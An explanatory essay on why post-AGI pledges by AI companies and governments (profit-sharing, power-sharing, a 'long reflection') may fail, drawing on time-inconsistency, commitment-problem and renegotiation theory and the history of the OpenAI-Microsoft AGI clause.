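# Time inconsistency of promises made by prospective winners of the AI race

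## What are the contenders in the AI race promising, and why might the promises fail?

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence powerful enough to change the economy and the balance of power as deeply as the industrial revolution did. Several companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, are trying to build it. OpenAI calls its goal artificial general intelligence (AGI), which its 2018 Charter defines as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Governments are in the race too. The National's *Anthropic commits 5% stake to 'public benefit fund' amid growing AI backlash* (2026) reports that President Trump opposes regulating AI because he thinks it would put the United States at a disadvantage against China.

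Much of the worry about this race concerns an "intelligence explosion", a period in which AI systems do the research that improves AI, so that progress compounds and a small lead can grow into a large one. The extreme outcome is a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that its holder can get its way against all others combined and keep doing so. A prospective winner is any company, government or faction with a real chance of gaining that advantage through AI. A faction might be a few executives who control a company's most capable systems, or a group of officers inside a state.

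Nobody knows whether anyone will ever hold such a lead, and OpenAI says it wants many companies to succeed rather than a single winner. But promises become a problem well short of total dominance, once one party is so far ahead that the others can no longer punish it for breaking them.

### What the promisers would give up

A pledge is a promise that a contender makes before transformative AI arrives about what it will do afterwards. The term excludes promises about present conduct, such as the agreement on internal controls and outside auditors that technology executives signed at the White House in September 2026. Pledges differ in what the contender would have to give up, which could be money, a share of power, the race itself, or the right to decide humanity's future alone.

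Money is the most concrete. In Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026), the company committed 5 per cent of its shares to a new fund, subject to stockholders' approval, with another 2 per cent at the board's discretion for every 50 per cent rise in the company's value above a set baseline. If each step compounds on the last, a tenfold rise in value would trigger five of them and, should the board approve every one, bring the fund to 15 per cent. The first 5 per cent alone could be worth around $100 billion at the $2 trillion valuation that investors hope for, according to The New Indian Express' *From Carnegie to Claude*. The fund is a company that Anthropic wholly owns, so decisions about the money stay with Anthropic. (An older academic proposal, the Windfall Clause, would have AI companies sign such promises as contracts before the profits exist.)

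Contenders may promise to share power. In *Our principles*, OpenAI commits to resisting the consolidation of power "in the hands of the few" and says that democratic processes, not AI laboratories alone, should settle the key decisions about AI. Governments could make similar pledges to each other. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) examines one such agreement, in which the United States and China would divide future resources.

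A company can give up the race by stopping or by letting somebody else finish first. OpenAI's Charter includes a commitment to stop competing with a safety-minded project that is close to AGI. In *People must remain in control of the future* (late 2026), OpenAI went further in one respect, saying that it would rather never build superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, than build it in a way that surrenders humanity's control over its own future.

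The same statement also includes a pledge of the last kind, shared deliberation, which means leaving the large questions about humanity's future to a broad and unhurried process. OpenAI writes that how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence is a question "that society must answer". A company that keeps this pledge gives up the right to answer that question alone. Sharing power does not guarantee shared deliberation, because two governments could divide the world fairly between themselves and then settle its future without consulting anyone else.

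The pledges also fall due at different times, and their timing affects whether anyone can enforce them more than their wording does. Anthropic can move shares into a fund while competitors, investors and courts can still constrain it. A company that has promised to drop out of the race must do so while a rival is ahead, so at least one strong party is watching. Pledges to share power or deliberate together have the most at stake for everyone else, and they fall due after the promiser has won.

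### Deciding humanity's future later

Philosophers have worked out a form of shared deliberation called the "long reflection". Toby Ord and William MacAskill argue that once humanity has reduced the risk of its own extinction or permanent ruin to an acceptable level, it should spend a long time working out what is of value before starting ambitious and perhaps irreversible projects. The entry *Long reflection* on the Effective Altruism Forum collects estimates of how long this might take: "centuries (or more)" from Ord, perhaps tens of thousands of years from Hilary Greaves and colleagues, and perhaps a million from MacAskill. *Quotes about the long reflection* includes a passage from a research agenda that gives an example of a decision that should wait, whether to attempt to spread to the stars.

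One reason for the delay is that present societies may be as wrong about something as earlier ones were about slavery, which they defended with complete confidence. If such a mistake were built into the settlement of other star systems, it might be permanent, whereas a mistake people can undo sets them back a few decades. People who wait will also know more and may have much better tools for thinking. Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, calls it a widely held view that consequential agreements should wait until after a period of reflection, though its own paper argues for some exceptions.

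Plans for AI have adopted the idea of a long reflection. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda, includes it in a list of questions about what happens after the transition, near the question of how to avoid authoritarianism. Another question on the list is how little a successful US national project would need to intervene in other countries to keep the world stable. The agenda says people can leave this question to future superintelligent systems. Those systems would presumably belong to the US project, so the party whose restraint is in doubt would own the systems that decide how much it needs to intervene.

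The general weakness of postponing decisions about humanity's future is that it relies on the winner's continued restraint. Ord writes, in a passage that *For A Deep Reflection* quotes, that after the danger has passed "we will be able to take our time", where "we" means all of humanity. But if one company or government holds a decisive strategic advantage, humanity can take its time only as long as the holder allows it. The holder must keep the peace without steering the debate, leave distant resources alone while the debate continues, although it could take them at any moment, and give way if it dislikes the conclusion. On Ord's shortest estimate, this restraint has to last for centuries, through many changes of leadership. A plan to decide later therefore requires the holder to make a promise now that its successors must keep for longer than most states have existed.

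If power stays spread among several parties that can check one another, much less depends on whether any one of them keeps its promises. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) warns for a related reason against leaving every problem to superintelligence. The paper argues that waiting for AI makes sense in many cases, but that some solutions are available only while nobody knows who will gain power, so people who wait for AI to find them will miss the chance.

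### Why an honest promise can still fail

Economists have studied promises of this type for half a century, mostly promises by governments. *Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) is the standard source on the problem, which is called time inconsistency, and is part of the work that won the pair the 2004 Nobel memorial prize in economics. A plan is time-inconsistent when it is best to announce it now and best to abandon it when the time comes, even if nothing unexpected has happened.

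Patents are one of their examples. A government wants new inventions, and inventing is expensive, so it promises inventors a temporary monopoly on whatever they create. Inventors believe it and do the work. Once the invention exists, the monopoly does only harm, because it keeps the price high and the number of users low. The government would now serve its citizens best by cancelling the patent and letting everyone copy the product.

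Suppose an invention costs 60 to develop. Under a patent, the inventor earns 80 and the public gains 50, so society comes out 70 ahead. If the government cancels the patent after the work is done, the inventor earns nothing and the public gains 150, so society comes out 90 ahead. Cancelling is therefore better once the invention exists. But if inventors expect the government to cancel, they won't spend the 60, and society gets nothing.

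Kydland and Prescott give the patent case in words, and their general two-period model fits it. Let $x_1$ be the inventors' research effort in the first period, $x_2$ the public's use of the invention in the second, and $\pi_2$ the strength of patent protection in the second period. Research effort depends on the protection that inventors expect, $x_1 = X_1(\pi_2)$, and use depends on both, $x_2 = X_2(x_1, \pi_2)$. Society's welfare is $S$. (The first period's policy plays no part in the example.) The best protection to promise satisfies

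$$\frac{\partial S}{\partial x_2}\frac{\partial X_2}{\partial \pi_2}+\frac{\partial S}{\partial \pi_2}+\frac{\partial X_1}{\partial \pi_2}\left[\frac{\partial S}{\partial x_1}+\frac{\partial S}{\partial x_2}\frac{\partial X_2}{\partial x_1}\right]=0.$$

The first two terms are the effects of protection on an invention that already exists, and the last term is the effect of the promise on the research itself. By the second period the research is over and no decision can change it, so the government drops the last term and solves the shorter equation, which gives a different answer. The two answers agree only if the promise did not influence what people did earlier, or if what they did earlier made no difference to welfare. A pledge has little point if it influences nobody, so the pledges worth making generally have this problem, unless the promiser would have wanted to do the promised thing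 anyway.

The government in this story meant its promise and wanted the same thing throughout, the welfare of its citizens. Kydland and Prescott write that the failure "is not due to myopia". The prize committee's account, the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott's Contribution to Dynamic Macroeconomics* (2004), adds that the result requires neither a conflict of aims between government and citizens nor an unforeseen shock. Stokey (2003) notes in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years* that complaints about a greedy despot are easy to explain, whereas Kydland and Prescott found the problem in a society of identical households.

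A government can even break its word out of kindness. In another of their examples, it would be best if nobody built houses on a certain flood plain, and the government wants people to believe it will never pay for dams there. People build anyway because they know the government will protect them once families live on the plain, and it does.

The prospective winner of the AI race is worse placed to keep its promises than this benevolent government. In addition to the problem of timing, a company or a state has interests of its own that conflict with those of the people it made promises to. Still, time inconsistency does not make every promise fail. Governments mostly honour patents, and Kydland and Prescott remark that few people would seriously consider it reasonable policy to cancel them.

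Patents work because the government's commitment to them is credible. A commitment is credible when others can rely on it because the promiser will be unable or unwilling to break it. Courts partly prevent a government from cancelling patents at will. Henderson, in his short biography of Kydland, describes the United States Constitution and the independent judges who enforce it as one way of handling time inconsistency. The government is also unwilling to cancel patents because it will want more inventions next year, and future inventors are watching. Both constraints come from outside the promise, and a decisive strategic advantage could remove them. Forethought argues that reputation and sanctions similarly give countries a reason to keep treaties today, but stop mattering to a great power that can gain a decisive advantage over the others by reneging.

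### Three ways to lose a pledge

Suppose a company promises to leave the settlement of other star systems to shared deliberation, and then wins the race. The promise can fail in three ways that look similar to outsiders.

The company may break its promise, which is called unilateral breach. For example, its leaders might start launching probes while the deliberation is still going on because nobody can stop them anymore. If their incentives have changed but their values have not, this is strategic reneging, the case that Kydland and Prescott's theory describes.

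The company may instead get the promise changed with the agreement of everyone who has to sign. It could offer the governments in the arrangement a generous payment to end the deliberation early. By then they would have little bargaining power left, and the money would be worth more to them than a say they may never get to use, so they would accept. No one would have broken a promise, but those who relied on the arrangement and had no vote on changing it would lose, including future generations.

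Promises may also fail through value drift, in which the people in charge come to want something else. New leaders who never cared for the deliberation may take over, or the old ones may change their minds after years of taking advice from their own AI systems. Forethought raises a version of this problem for states, which may be unsure how their collective values and ways of deciding will evolve, especially if the officials responsible do not fully trust or understand the AI advice they receive. Kydland and Prescott treated changing preferences as separate from their own case. They assumed a fixed and agreed objective, unlike earlier work by the economist Robert Pollak, in which each generation has different preferences.

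A large penalty might deter a company from breaking its pledge, but it does nothing if those entitled to collect the penalty agree to waive it. Choosing honest leaders helps prevent deliberate breach, but helps much less once others replace them.

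## Why would a winner want to break a promise it was glad to make?

Forethought gives an example of two rival powers, modelled on the United States and China, that each control 10 units of resources today. One of them will gain a decisive strategic advantage, and each thinks it has an even chance of winning. The winner will control 10,000 units and the loser will fall to 1. Before the race ends, each promises to split the prize equally if it wins, so that both will finish with 5,000 units either way.

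Both powers have good reason to agree. Without the promise they face a coin flip between 10,000 and 1, and almost anyone who dislikes risk would rather have a sure 5,000. The promise is attractive because it protects each power against losing, but once one of them has won, the winner no longer needs that protection. The winner is like a homeowner whose insurance premium, half of everything he owns, is due at the end of a year in which his house did not burn down.

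### When keeping the promise pays

The winner will compare two outcomes. Let $W$ be the resources it holds, $s$ the share it promised, and $u$ its valuation, meaning how much any given quantity of resources is worth to it. Let $C$ be its breach cost, which is everything it loses by breaking its word, from penalties and lost partners to its own discomfort. Keeping the promise gives it $u(W-s)$ and breaking it gives $u(W)-C$, so it keeps the promise only if

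$$C \ge u(W)-u(W-s).$$

For a winner who values every unit equally, the right-hand side is just the promised share. The breach cost must then be worth at least 5,000 units. (A winner who had little use for the second 5,000 would need much less deterring.)

After the victory, the penalty would have to be 5,000 units, which is 500 times what either power owns today. Taking all 10 of a power's units would ruin it now, but a penalty of that size would be far too small after the victory. The loser would have only one unit with which to do 5,000 units of damage.

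Costs that the winner has already paid don't count towards $C$, because it has paid them whether or not it keeps its word. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, apply this to a United States that wants to convince its rivals that it would never use powerful AI to threaten their survival. It could make an expensive gesture today. But an aggressive government would be willing to make the same gesture, since it too wants to avoid an attack while it is still vulnerable, and it has more to gain than a restrained government from getting through that period. Once the aggressive government had the advantage, the money already spent would give it no reason to hold back.

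### Why patience stops helping

Most promises that nobody enforces survive because the parties expect to deal with each other again. Suppose that breaking a promise brings a one-off gain $g$, and that the other side responds by withholding cooperation worth $l$ in every later period. Let $d$ be the weight that the promiser puts on the next period, so that $d=0.9$ means a unit next year is worth nine-tenths of a unit now. The losses add up to $dl+d^2l+d^3l+\dots$, and the promiser resists temptation only if

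$$g \le \frac{d\,l}{1-d}.$$

If the gain is 10 and the yearly loss is 2, a promiser with $d=0.9$ stands to lose 18 and keeps its word, while one with $d=0.8$ stands to lose only 8 and breaks it. So in ordinary dealings it makes sense to prefer partners who think ahead.

In the two-power example, the winner gains 5,000 by breaking the promise, and the loser cannot withhold more than it has, so $l$ is at most 1. The winner would keep the promise only if $d$ were about 0.9998 or more, which means caring about next year almost as much as this one. If the loser's cooperation is worth 0.1, $d$ must be at least about 0.99998. If it is worth nothing, no $d$ below 1 is high enough. A decisive advantage pushes $l$ towards zero because the winner can make or take whatever the others used to supply. Patience may even make the winner less likely to keep the promise, since a winner who plans centuries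 ahead can find more uses for another 5,000 units.

*Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) gives the example of two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but would rather live in peace than have a gunfight. Without a sheriff, neither can credibly promise to leave the other alone. Even if both care about the long run, the threat of retaliation can't deter betrayal, because the victim would be dead.

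Forethought thinks that repeated dealings could hold two great powers to a bargain if each can observe the other's resources and capabilities, both care enough about future cooperation, and they grow at the same pace, so that no single defection can be decisive. Anyone racing for a decisive strategic advantage is trying to get far enough ahead that the last condition fails.

### Who could still punish the winner?

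The loser in the example has almost nothing to bargain with. A real winner would also have to deal with customers, investors, staff, courts, voters and other states, and would lose something if they turned against it.

*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) offers a way to measure how much a winner would lose by breaking its promise. The model concerns humans bargaining with AI systems, but Mohseni notes that if AI remains a tool, the stronger party is the people who control it. The weaker side's leverage comes from dependence, which is the fraction of the stronger side's output that would disappear without the weaker side's cooperation, and from the damage the weaker side could do, measured as a fraction of the same output. A stronger party that doesn't care about the weaker one will concede at most the sum of the two. If a winner would lose 30 per cent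 of its output without everyone else's cooperation, and they could destroy another 10 per cent, it would concede at most 40 per cent of the resources. In the two-power example, the winner would lose 4,000 units by breaking its promise to share half and gain 5,000, so it would break the promise.

Customers, investors and staff have the first kind of leverage. A company in the middle of the race needs revenue, capital for data centres, and researchers who could leave for a competitor. If it wins, its own AI systems can do the research, its own production can pay for the data centres, and its customers have no comparable company to switch to. Being numerous doesn't help these groups much either. Mohseni shows that when the stronger side can buy the same input from several identical groups, each group ends up with only what it would have had without a deal, however badly the stronger side needs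 the input. So investors whom the company could replace one at a time have leverage only if they act together.

Courts, voters and rival states can restrain a winner mostly by punishing it. Courts are probably the most durable check on a company, because even a company far ahead of its competitors operates in a country that can enforce its laws. But a large fine may not deter the winner, because, as Patell and Guest observe, sums that are very large by present standards might not matter much to whoever controls AI if it brings massive economic growth. And if the winner is the government itself, or a faction inside it, the courts depend on the party they are supposed to restrain. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that a superintelligence strong enough to give a state dominance abroad would give its controllers unprecedented power at home, probably too much for democratic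 checks and balances to survive.

Voters may be a weak check from the start when the promise was made to foreigners. Patell and Guest doubt that Americans would want to punish their leaders for breaking a promise to an adversary, especially if the breach seemed to benefit the United States.

Rival states lose the threat of sanctions, and the harm they can do also shrinks relative to the winner's wealth. An attack that destroys 5 units of wealth would take half of what a power has today, but only one part in two thousand of what the winner would have. Patell and Guest think the winner would still lose something by breaking its promise, because ruling as a hated tyrant is worse than leading a prosperous world that admires you. They conclude that this loss is probably too small to make a promise credible without other measures.

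### The most that a rising power can promise

Fearon tried to explain why rational leaders go to war when fighting destroys things they could have divided between them. Part of his answer is a commitment problem that arises even when states understand each other's aims perfectly and those aims never change. A state that is growing stronger could promise to make only modest demands in the future, and both it and its rival would prefer that arrangement to a war. But once it is stronger, it will make larger demands because its rival will have to accept them. The declining state sees this coming and may attack while it still has a chance of winning. In Fearon's account, it fears the peace it will have to accept rather than a later invasion.

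Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) derives a limit on how much a rising power can credibly promise. Nobody will believe a promise that would leave the promiser with less than it could get by force, so the most it can credibly promise is the total to be divided minus what it could get by fighting. In the two-power example, the winner can take all 10,000 units with almost no losses, so it can credibly promise almost nothing. If taking everything would start a war that left it with 6,000 units, it could credibly promise 4,000, which is still less than half.

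In Powell's model, the two sides can also end up fighting although both would prefer a bargain. Suppose two states divide benefits worth 1 every year, and a war would permanently destroy a tenth of them. Each has an even chance of winning a war today, but next year one state's chance will rise to 80 per cent and stay there.

- If the declining state fights now, it can expect $0.5 \times 0.9 = 0.45$ a year.
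- If it waits, the rising state will be able to secure $0.8 \times 0.9 = 0.72$ a year by force, so the declining state can count on no more than 0.28.

The rising state can try to make up for this by handing over all of the first year's benefits. That is not enough to prevent war if the declining state values next year's benefits at more than about 76 per cent of this year's. If the rising state's chance of victory were to rise only to 55 per cent, the declining state could count on 0.505 a year and would keep the peace. When the states are very patient, war follows if the chance of victory rises by more than about 11 percentage points. Powell concludes that large, rapid shifts in power lead to war, and he finds the same mechanism in models of coups and civil wars, where the parties are factions within one country.

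In economics, the Coase theorem is the idea that people who can bargain freely will reach an efficient arrangement whoever holds the rights at the start. A version for domestic politics would hold that societies adopt efficient policies whoever holds power, because everyone else could pay the powerful to agree. Acemoglu (2002), in *Why Not a Political Coase Theorem?*, explains why this fails. The state enforces contracts between private parties, but nobody can enforce contracts against those who control the state. A ruler can accept payment for restraint and then break the deal. He also cannot safely give up power in exchange for a pension, since his successors could stop paying it.

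When a company makes a pledge as a private party, a court has authority over both sides. If the company then gains a decisive strategic advantage, no court has that authority over it, even though the wording of the pledge hasn't changed.

In *The Political Coase Theorem*, Galiani, Torrens and Yanguas report a laboratory test in which players reached better joint outcomes when they had more ways to commit themselves, even if some players had more of these than others. This is some evidence that commitment matters, but a laboratory game can't reproduce the stakes of the AI race, so the result doesn't show how much it would matter there.

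### What rivals do when they expect a breach

Rivals can make the same calculation. If both powers in the example trust the promise completely, each expects 5,000 units whether it wins or loses. An extra percentage point of chance of winning is then worth nothing, so neither has much reason to hurry. If neither trusts the promise, that percentage point is worth about 100 units, ten times everything either of them owns today, so both will spend heavily and accept risks to move faster.

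An honest contender suffers from this problem as much as a dishonest one. Its rivals have to act before they know which it is, because by the time they found out, they could do nothing about it.

Rivals can respond by racing harder or by attacking early. Katzke and Futerman argue that if superintelligence really would be decisive, nuclear-armed rivals would see an American project to build it as a threat to their existence. They might judge that a limited strike on data centres and chip factories, perhaps by cyberattack, was less dangerous than letting the project finish. Katzke and Futerman think a state can race without a serious risk of war only if its rivals don't understand what is at stake, don't know about the project, or think they can win. If rivals think they can win, the race is close and victory uncertain. The essay *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* applies Fearon's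 theory to the same period and also finds a significant risk of pre-emptive war. Patell and Guest point out that others who have studied the question put the probability much lower.

Fearon's own example is the First World War. German leaders in 1914 feared Russia's growing military power, and Russia had an interest in calming them. It could in principle have promised to show restraint in the Balkans, where a more aggressive policy might have destabilised Austria-Hungary. Fearon thinks such a promise would have been so plainly unenforceable that it wasn't worth proposing. Once Russia was stronger, Austria would have had to put up with a more aggressive policy, and Russia would have been drawn into pursuing one whatever it had originally intended.

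He does not claim that this caused the war. German leaders seem to have hoped at first that Russia would accept Austria's demands on Serbia, and their fear of a stronger Russia made them more willing to gamble. The same caution probably applies to AI. A promise that nobody believes makes every other source of conflict more dangerous, but it doesn't necessarily start a war on its own.

The rising power also loses from this, since rivals may attack it over a promise it hasn't broken. Fearon notes that it can therefore have an incentive to limit its own strength. In European diplomacy, states that gained territory sometimes let their rivals make compensating gains, and he suggests that this reduced the rivals' temptation to attack.

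### Would the winner be that far ahead, and would it be alone?

The argument so far assumes a winner that can take everything and knows it, but there are good reasons to doubt that anyone will be in this position. Katzke and Futerman write that AI would be decisive only if it increased military capability too quickly for rivals to keep up and could neutralise their nuclear weapons. Patell and Guest think it is "not at all clear" that such an advantage is possible, since the leader would have to reduce the expected harm from retaliation to a level it could tolerate.

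A winner that doubts it could take everything will find its promise easier to keep. Suppose the winner in the two-power example values every unit equally and would be left with nothing if it tried to take everything and failed. It should keep the promise unless it thinks the attempt is more likely than not to succeed, and if failure could mean nuclear war, it should want much better odds. The winner's doubt also reassures its rivals, who may expect to catch up in a few years. If they do, Patell and Guest note, they need to trust the leader's restraint only until the situation changes.

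But a winner doesn't need a decisive advantage to break its promise. In the case built on Powell's model, the stronger state still had a one-in-five chance of losing a war, yet its rival could count on only 28 per cent of the benefits, where an even split had been possible before. If AI gives one party a large but not overwhelming lead, that party will probably keep part of its promise, and how much it keeps will depend on how much damage the others can still do.

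Another objection is that winners are coalitions. A company has a board, executives, engineers and security staff, and relies on chip makers and a government's goodwill. A state has an army, ministries and regions that can refuse orders. Some of these people will care about the promise, and others may worry that a leader who cheats outsiders will cheat them next. If enough of them refuse to cooperate, the breach cost could be very high even though no outsider can impose it.

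This seems right for the early period, but Mohseni's results on interchangeable suppliers apply inside the coalition too. Engineers whose work an AI system can do have lost their veto. People keep theirs only if they control something the leader cannot get elsewhere. In one of Mohseni's computed examples, such a group remains well off until the stronger side is nearly independent, while everybody else falls behind much earlier. Coalition members can also use their leverage to bargain for a larger share for themselves. Powell's factions have the same trouble trusting each other as his states do, so an early agreement about the spoils may not last either.

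How long a winner needs its coalition depends largely on when robots can do the physical work. An AI system may be able to replace a lawyer or a programmer well before robots can build chip factories and maintain power stations. Until they can, the people who run those facilities could make a winner keep its promises to others, if they act together and care about those promises.

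## Can the parties agree to rewrite the promise later?

Anyone with the power to hold a winner to its promise also has the power to release it. A rival government that can impose sanctions, for example, can also accept a payment to lift them. Economists call it renegotiation when everyone whose consent counts agrees to change a promise. They often welcome it, since people seldom agree to a change that makes them worse off. But the prospect of renegotiation weakens the threats that make people keep promises they would rather break.

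### Penalties that both sides would rather waive

An agreement is renegotiation-proof if the parties able to change it would never all want to replace it later. The idea comes partly from 1980s work on contracts. *Incomplete Contracts and Renegotiation* (Moore and Hart, 1988) studies parties who cannot describe every future situation precisely enough for a court to check which one has arisen. Such parties can include a procedure for revising the terms as they learn more, but they can also agree to replace the whole contract, which limits what the procedure can achieve. Mathias Dewatripont, Oliver Hart and Jean Tirole applied similar reasoning to long-term contracts in the same period. If the parties can foresee how they will renegotiate, they can write the renegotiated terms into the contract from the start, so a contract they will later rewrite achieves nothing that a renegotiation-proof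 one could not.

In the two-power example, the winner has promised to give up 5,000 of its 10,000 units. Suppose an outside body could enforce a penalty, and the treaty requires a winner who keeps everything to destroy 6,000 units. If the penalty were carried out, breaking the promise would leave the winner with 4,000 units, less than the 5,000 it would have if it kept the promise. But destroying the wealth does nothing for the loser, so after the breach both sides would do better to cancel the penalty and share the 6,000 units. If they split them equally, the winner gives the loser 3,000 and ends up with 7,000, so it breaks the promise.

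If the winner must instead pay the 6,000 units to the loser, the loser has no reason to waive any of the penalty, because it would lose whatever it waived. Breaking the promise would leave the winner with 4,000, so it keeps its word. The penalty is the same size in both treaties, but it survives renegotiation only when the loser receives it.

### Forgiveness and penance

Without an outside enforcer, the two sides have to enforce an agreement by punishing each other. The standard model is the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which two players choose in every round whether to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets 2. If both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. In a single round, each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, so cooperation depends on what would happen in later rounds.

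The simplest threat is to never cooperate again with someone who has cheated. A cheater then gains 1 unit once and loses 1 unit in every later round, which deters any player who gives the next round at least half the weight of the present one.

Farrell and Maskin (1989), in *Renegotiation in Repeated Games*, doubted that anyone would carry out this threat. Permanent punishment gives both players 1 in every round when they could have 2, so the victim loses as much from it as the offender. One of them would propose overlooking the offence, and the other would agree. Players who believe they could have cooperated for ever, as the threat requires, have no reason to stop because one of them cheated. But if both expect forgiveness, the threat no longer deters them, and they will cheat again.

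Farrell and Maskin count a plan as credible only if it never leads the players to a point where both would rather switch to another part of it. They call such a plan weakly renegotiation-proof. Permanent punishment fails this test because after an offence both players would rather go back to cooperating. B. Douglas Bernheim and Debraj Ray reached the same definition independently, and Ray (2006), in *Renegotiation in Repeated Games*, describes the plans that pass as "immune to collective rethinking". The test is weak because a plan to defect in every round also passes, since it contains nothing better to switch to. Farrell and Maskin therefore add a stronger version, which also requires that the players never both prefer another plan that passes the weak test.

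Cooperation can survive the weak test if a player who cheats then cooperates for one round while the victim defects, after which both return to cooperation. The table shows each possible response to a player who cheats in the first round.

| Response | Offender's payoffs, rounds 1 to 4 | Victim's payoffs, rounds 1 to 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent punishment | 3, 1, 1, 1 | 0, 1, 1, 1 |
| Immediate forgiveness | 3, 2, 2, 2 | 0, 2, 2, 2 |
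| Penance | 3, 0, 2, 2 | 0, 3, 2, 2 |

The victim gets 3 in the penance round and would get only 2 by forgiving at once, so it has no reason to forgive early. The offender gained 1 by cheating and loses 2 in the next round, so cheating doesn't pay if

$$1 \le 2d,$$

where $d$ is the weight it puts on the next round. That means $d$ must be at least one half. The offender might also refuse to do penance, and defect while the victim is defecting. It would then get 1 instead of 0 in that round, but it would still owe the penance in the next one, where it would get 0 instead of 2. The condition is the same.

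The threshold for permanent punishment is also one half, so in this game the players lose nothing by being able to renegotiate. Van Damme (1986), in *Renegotiation-Proof Equilibria in Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, proved a general version of this, in which the punishing player always gains by carrying out the punishment. The article, published under the same title in 1989, disproved Farrell's 1983 conjecture that only constant defection would survive renegotiation.

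Penance requires a punishment that hurts the offender without hurting the victim, and many relationships don't offer one. In a 2025 note, CERF, a finance research centre at Cambridge, says that renegotiation "has no bite" in a prisoner's dilemma but matters where only a wasteful punishment can sustain cooperation. Farrell and Maskin's examples include two firms that agree to keep prices high. If one firm has only a small share of the profits, the other can punish it only by cutting prices so far that it hurts itself as well. When both firms are very patient, the most profitable agreement survives only if each firm gets almost a third of the profits. (Günther, Kuzmics and Salomon (2019), in *A note on "Renegotiation in repeated games"*, found a faulty step in Farrell and Maskin's general proof and repaired it under slightly stricter conditions. The penance example doesn't depend on that proof.)

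Some economists think the test is too demanding. In *Explicit Renegotiation in Repeated Games*, Safronov and Strulovici treat a proposal to forgive as a move in the game that players can punish. If anyone who proposes forgiveness is punished for it, even wasteful punishments may be credible. But this works only if the player who hears the proposal can punish the player who makes it.

### What a loser's claim is worth afterwards

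The offender in the game accepts a bad round as penance because the victim would otherwise keep withholding cooperation worth 2 units a round. A winner with a decisive strategic advantage has no such reason to do penance. The loser in the two-power example has almost nothing to withhold, so it cannot demand a penance large enough to cancel the winner's gain.

The loser then holds a claim to 5,000 units that nobody will enforce, and it will sell the claim for very little. Suppose the winner offers to raise the loser's wealth from 1 unit to 2 if it signs a release. The loser should accept if it has no chance of collecting the 5,000, and should probably accept even if it has some chance. Forethought assumes that both powers care about the order of magnitude of their wealth, so each doubling matters equally. Getting from 1 to 5,000 takes a little over twelve doublings, so one certain doubling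 is better than any chance of less than about 8 per cent of getting all twelve. The loser sells its share for so little because of the same dislike of risk that made the powers want the agreement before the race.

Something similar has happened to people with legally valid claims. In the 1990s the Russian government gave every citizen a voucher for a share of the national wealth. Forethought recounts that most people, who were living through hyperinflation and knew little about shares, sold theirs almost immediately for trivial sums, and a few insiders ended up with most of the wealth. The sellers' mistake was partly ignorance, but the loser of an AI race could understand exactly what it was selling and still be right to sell.

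Even a very powerful winner may have some breach cost, which gives it a reason to buy a release instead of simply breaking the promise. Suppose that breaking the promise would gain it 5,000 units but cost it 6,000, through resignations, lawsuits, the contempt of other countries and its leaders' own guilt. Without a release, it would keep its word. If it can buy one for 1 or 2 units, its staff may not resign, its lawyers will have a signed document, and its leaders can tell themselves that everyone agreed. Some observers would see that the other party had little choice because it had nothing left to bargain with. Their anger would protect the promise only if it still cost the winner more than 5,000 units.

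For a promise to hold, therefore, the penalty for breaking it must be large, and the people who can waive that penalty must still want to keep it after the winner has won, when the winner can offer them almost anything.

### The people who never signed

In the cases so far, the party that would lose from a rewrite could at least refuse it. Many of the people a pledge would benefit cannot refuse, because they are not parties to it. A pledge to leave humanity's future to shared deliberation is mainly meant to benefit the public and people not yet born, but only companies and governments sign it.

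Suppose two governments promise each other that neither will settle other star systems until the deliberation is over. Each would gain 100 units by ending the deliberation early, and everyone else would lose 1,000. The treaty says that a government that ends it alone must pay the other 500. This penalty stops either government from acting alone, because the other would profit from collecting it and so wouldn't waive it. But if they end the deliberation together, neither wants to collect a penalty. They gain 200 between them, and the people who lose 1,000 have no right under the treaty to object.

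Farrell and Maskin's test considers only the players' payoffs, so it doesn't detect this kind of failure. Their two firms are a cartel, and a renegotiation-proof agreement between them reliably overcharges customers. If both governments would gain by ending the deliberation, they will not keep an agreement to continue it, even if that agreement is best for everyone else.

A third-party beneficiary is someone who did not sign a contract but whom the signatories meant it to benefit. Under American contract law, such a person can sometimes sue to enforce the contract. But the signatories can usually change it until the beneficiary has agreed to it, relied on it or gone to court. Courts are also reluctant to let members of the general public sue over a promise that benefits everybody. People alive today might overcome these obstacles if a contract named them clearly enough. People who will live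 three centuries from now can't yet agree to a contract, rely on it or sue, and the signatories may release each other from the promise long before they are born.

Rewriting the promise is harder with more signatories, since one government that cares about the deliberation can refuse its consent. Forethought notes that any one party to a collective deal can hold out for better terms. But such a party is usually willing to give up other people's protection in exchange for those terms.

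### How the AGI clause ended

OpenAI and Microsoft have already renegotiated a promise about what would happen after transformative AI. Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019 and became its preferred partner for selling its technology. The announcement of the deal limited the licence to "pre-AGI technologies". The programmer Simon Willison explains in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (2026) that Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology would become void once OpenAI's nonprofit board decided that the company had achieved AGI. On paper, the clause kept what might be OpenAI's most valuable technology under the control of an organisation whose stated mission was to benefit all of humanity, even if its largest investor objected.

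OpenAI and Microsoft then changed the clause several times.

- **2023:** A new agreement tied AGI to money. According to documents that *The Information* reported on in December 2024, OpenAI would achieve AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion.
- **October 2025:** OpenAI could still declare AGI, but an independent panel of experts would have to verify it. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would last until the panel did so or through 2030, whichever came first. Its rights to models and products would run through 2032 and would now cover models built after AGI.
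- **February 2026:** The companies stated jointly that the definition of AGI and the process for determining it were unchanged.
- **April 2026:** Two months later, they announced that OpenAI's payments to Microsoft would continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress".

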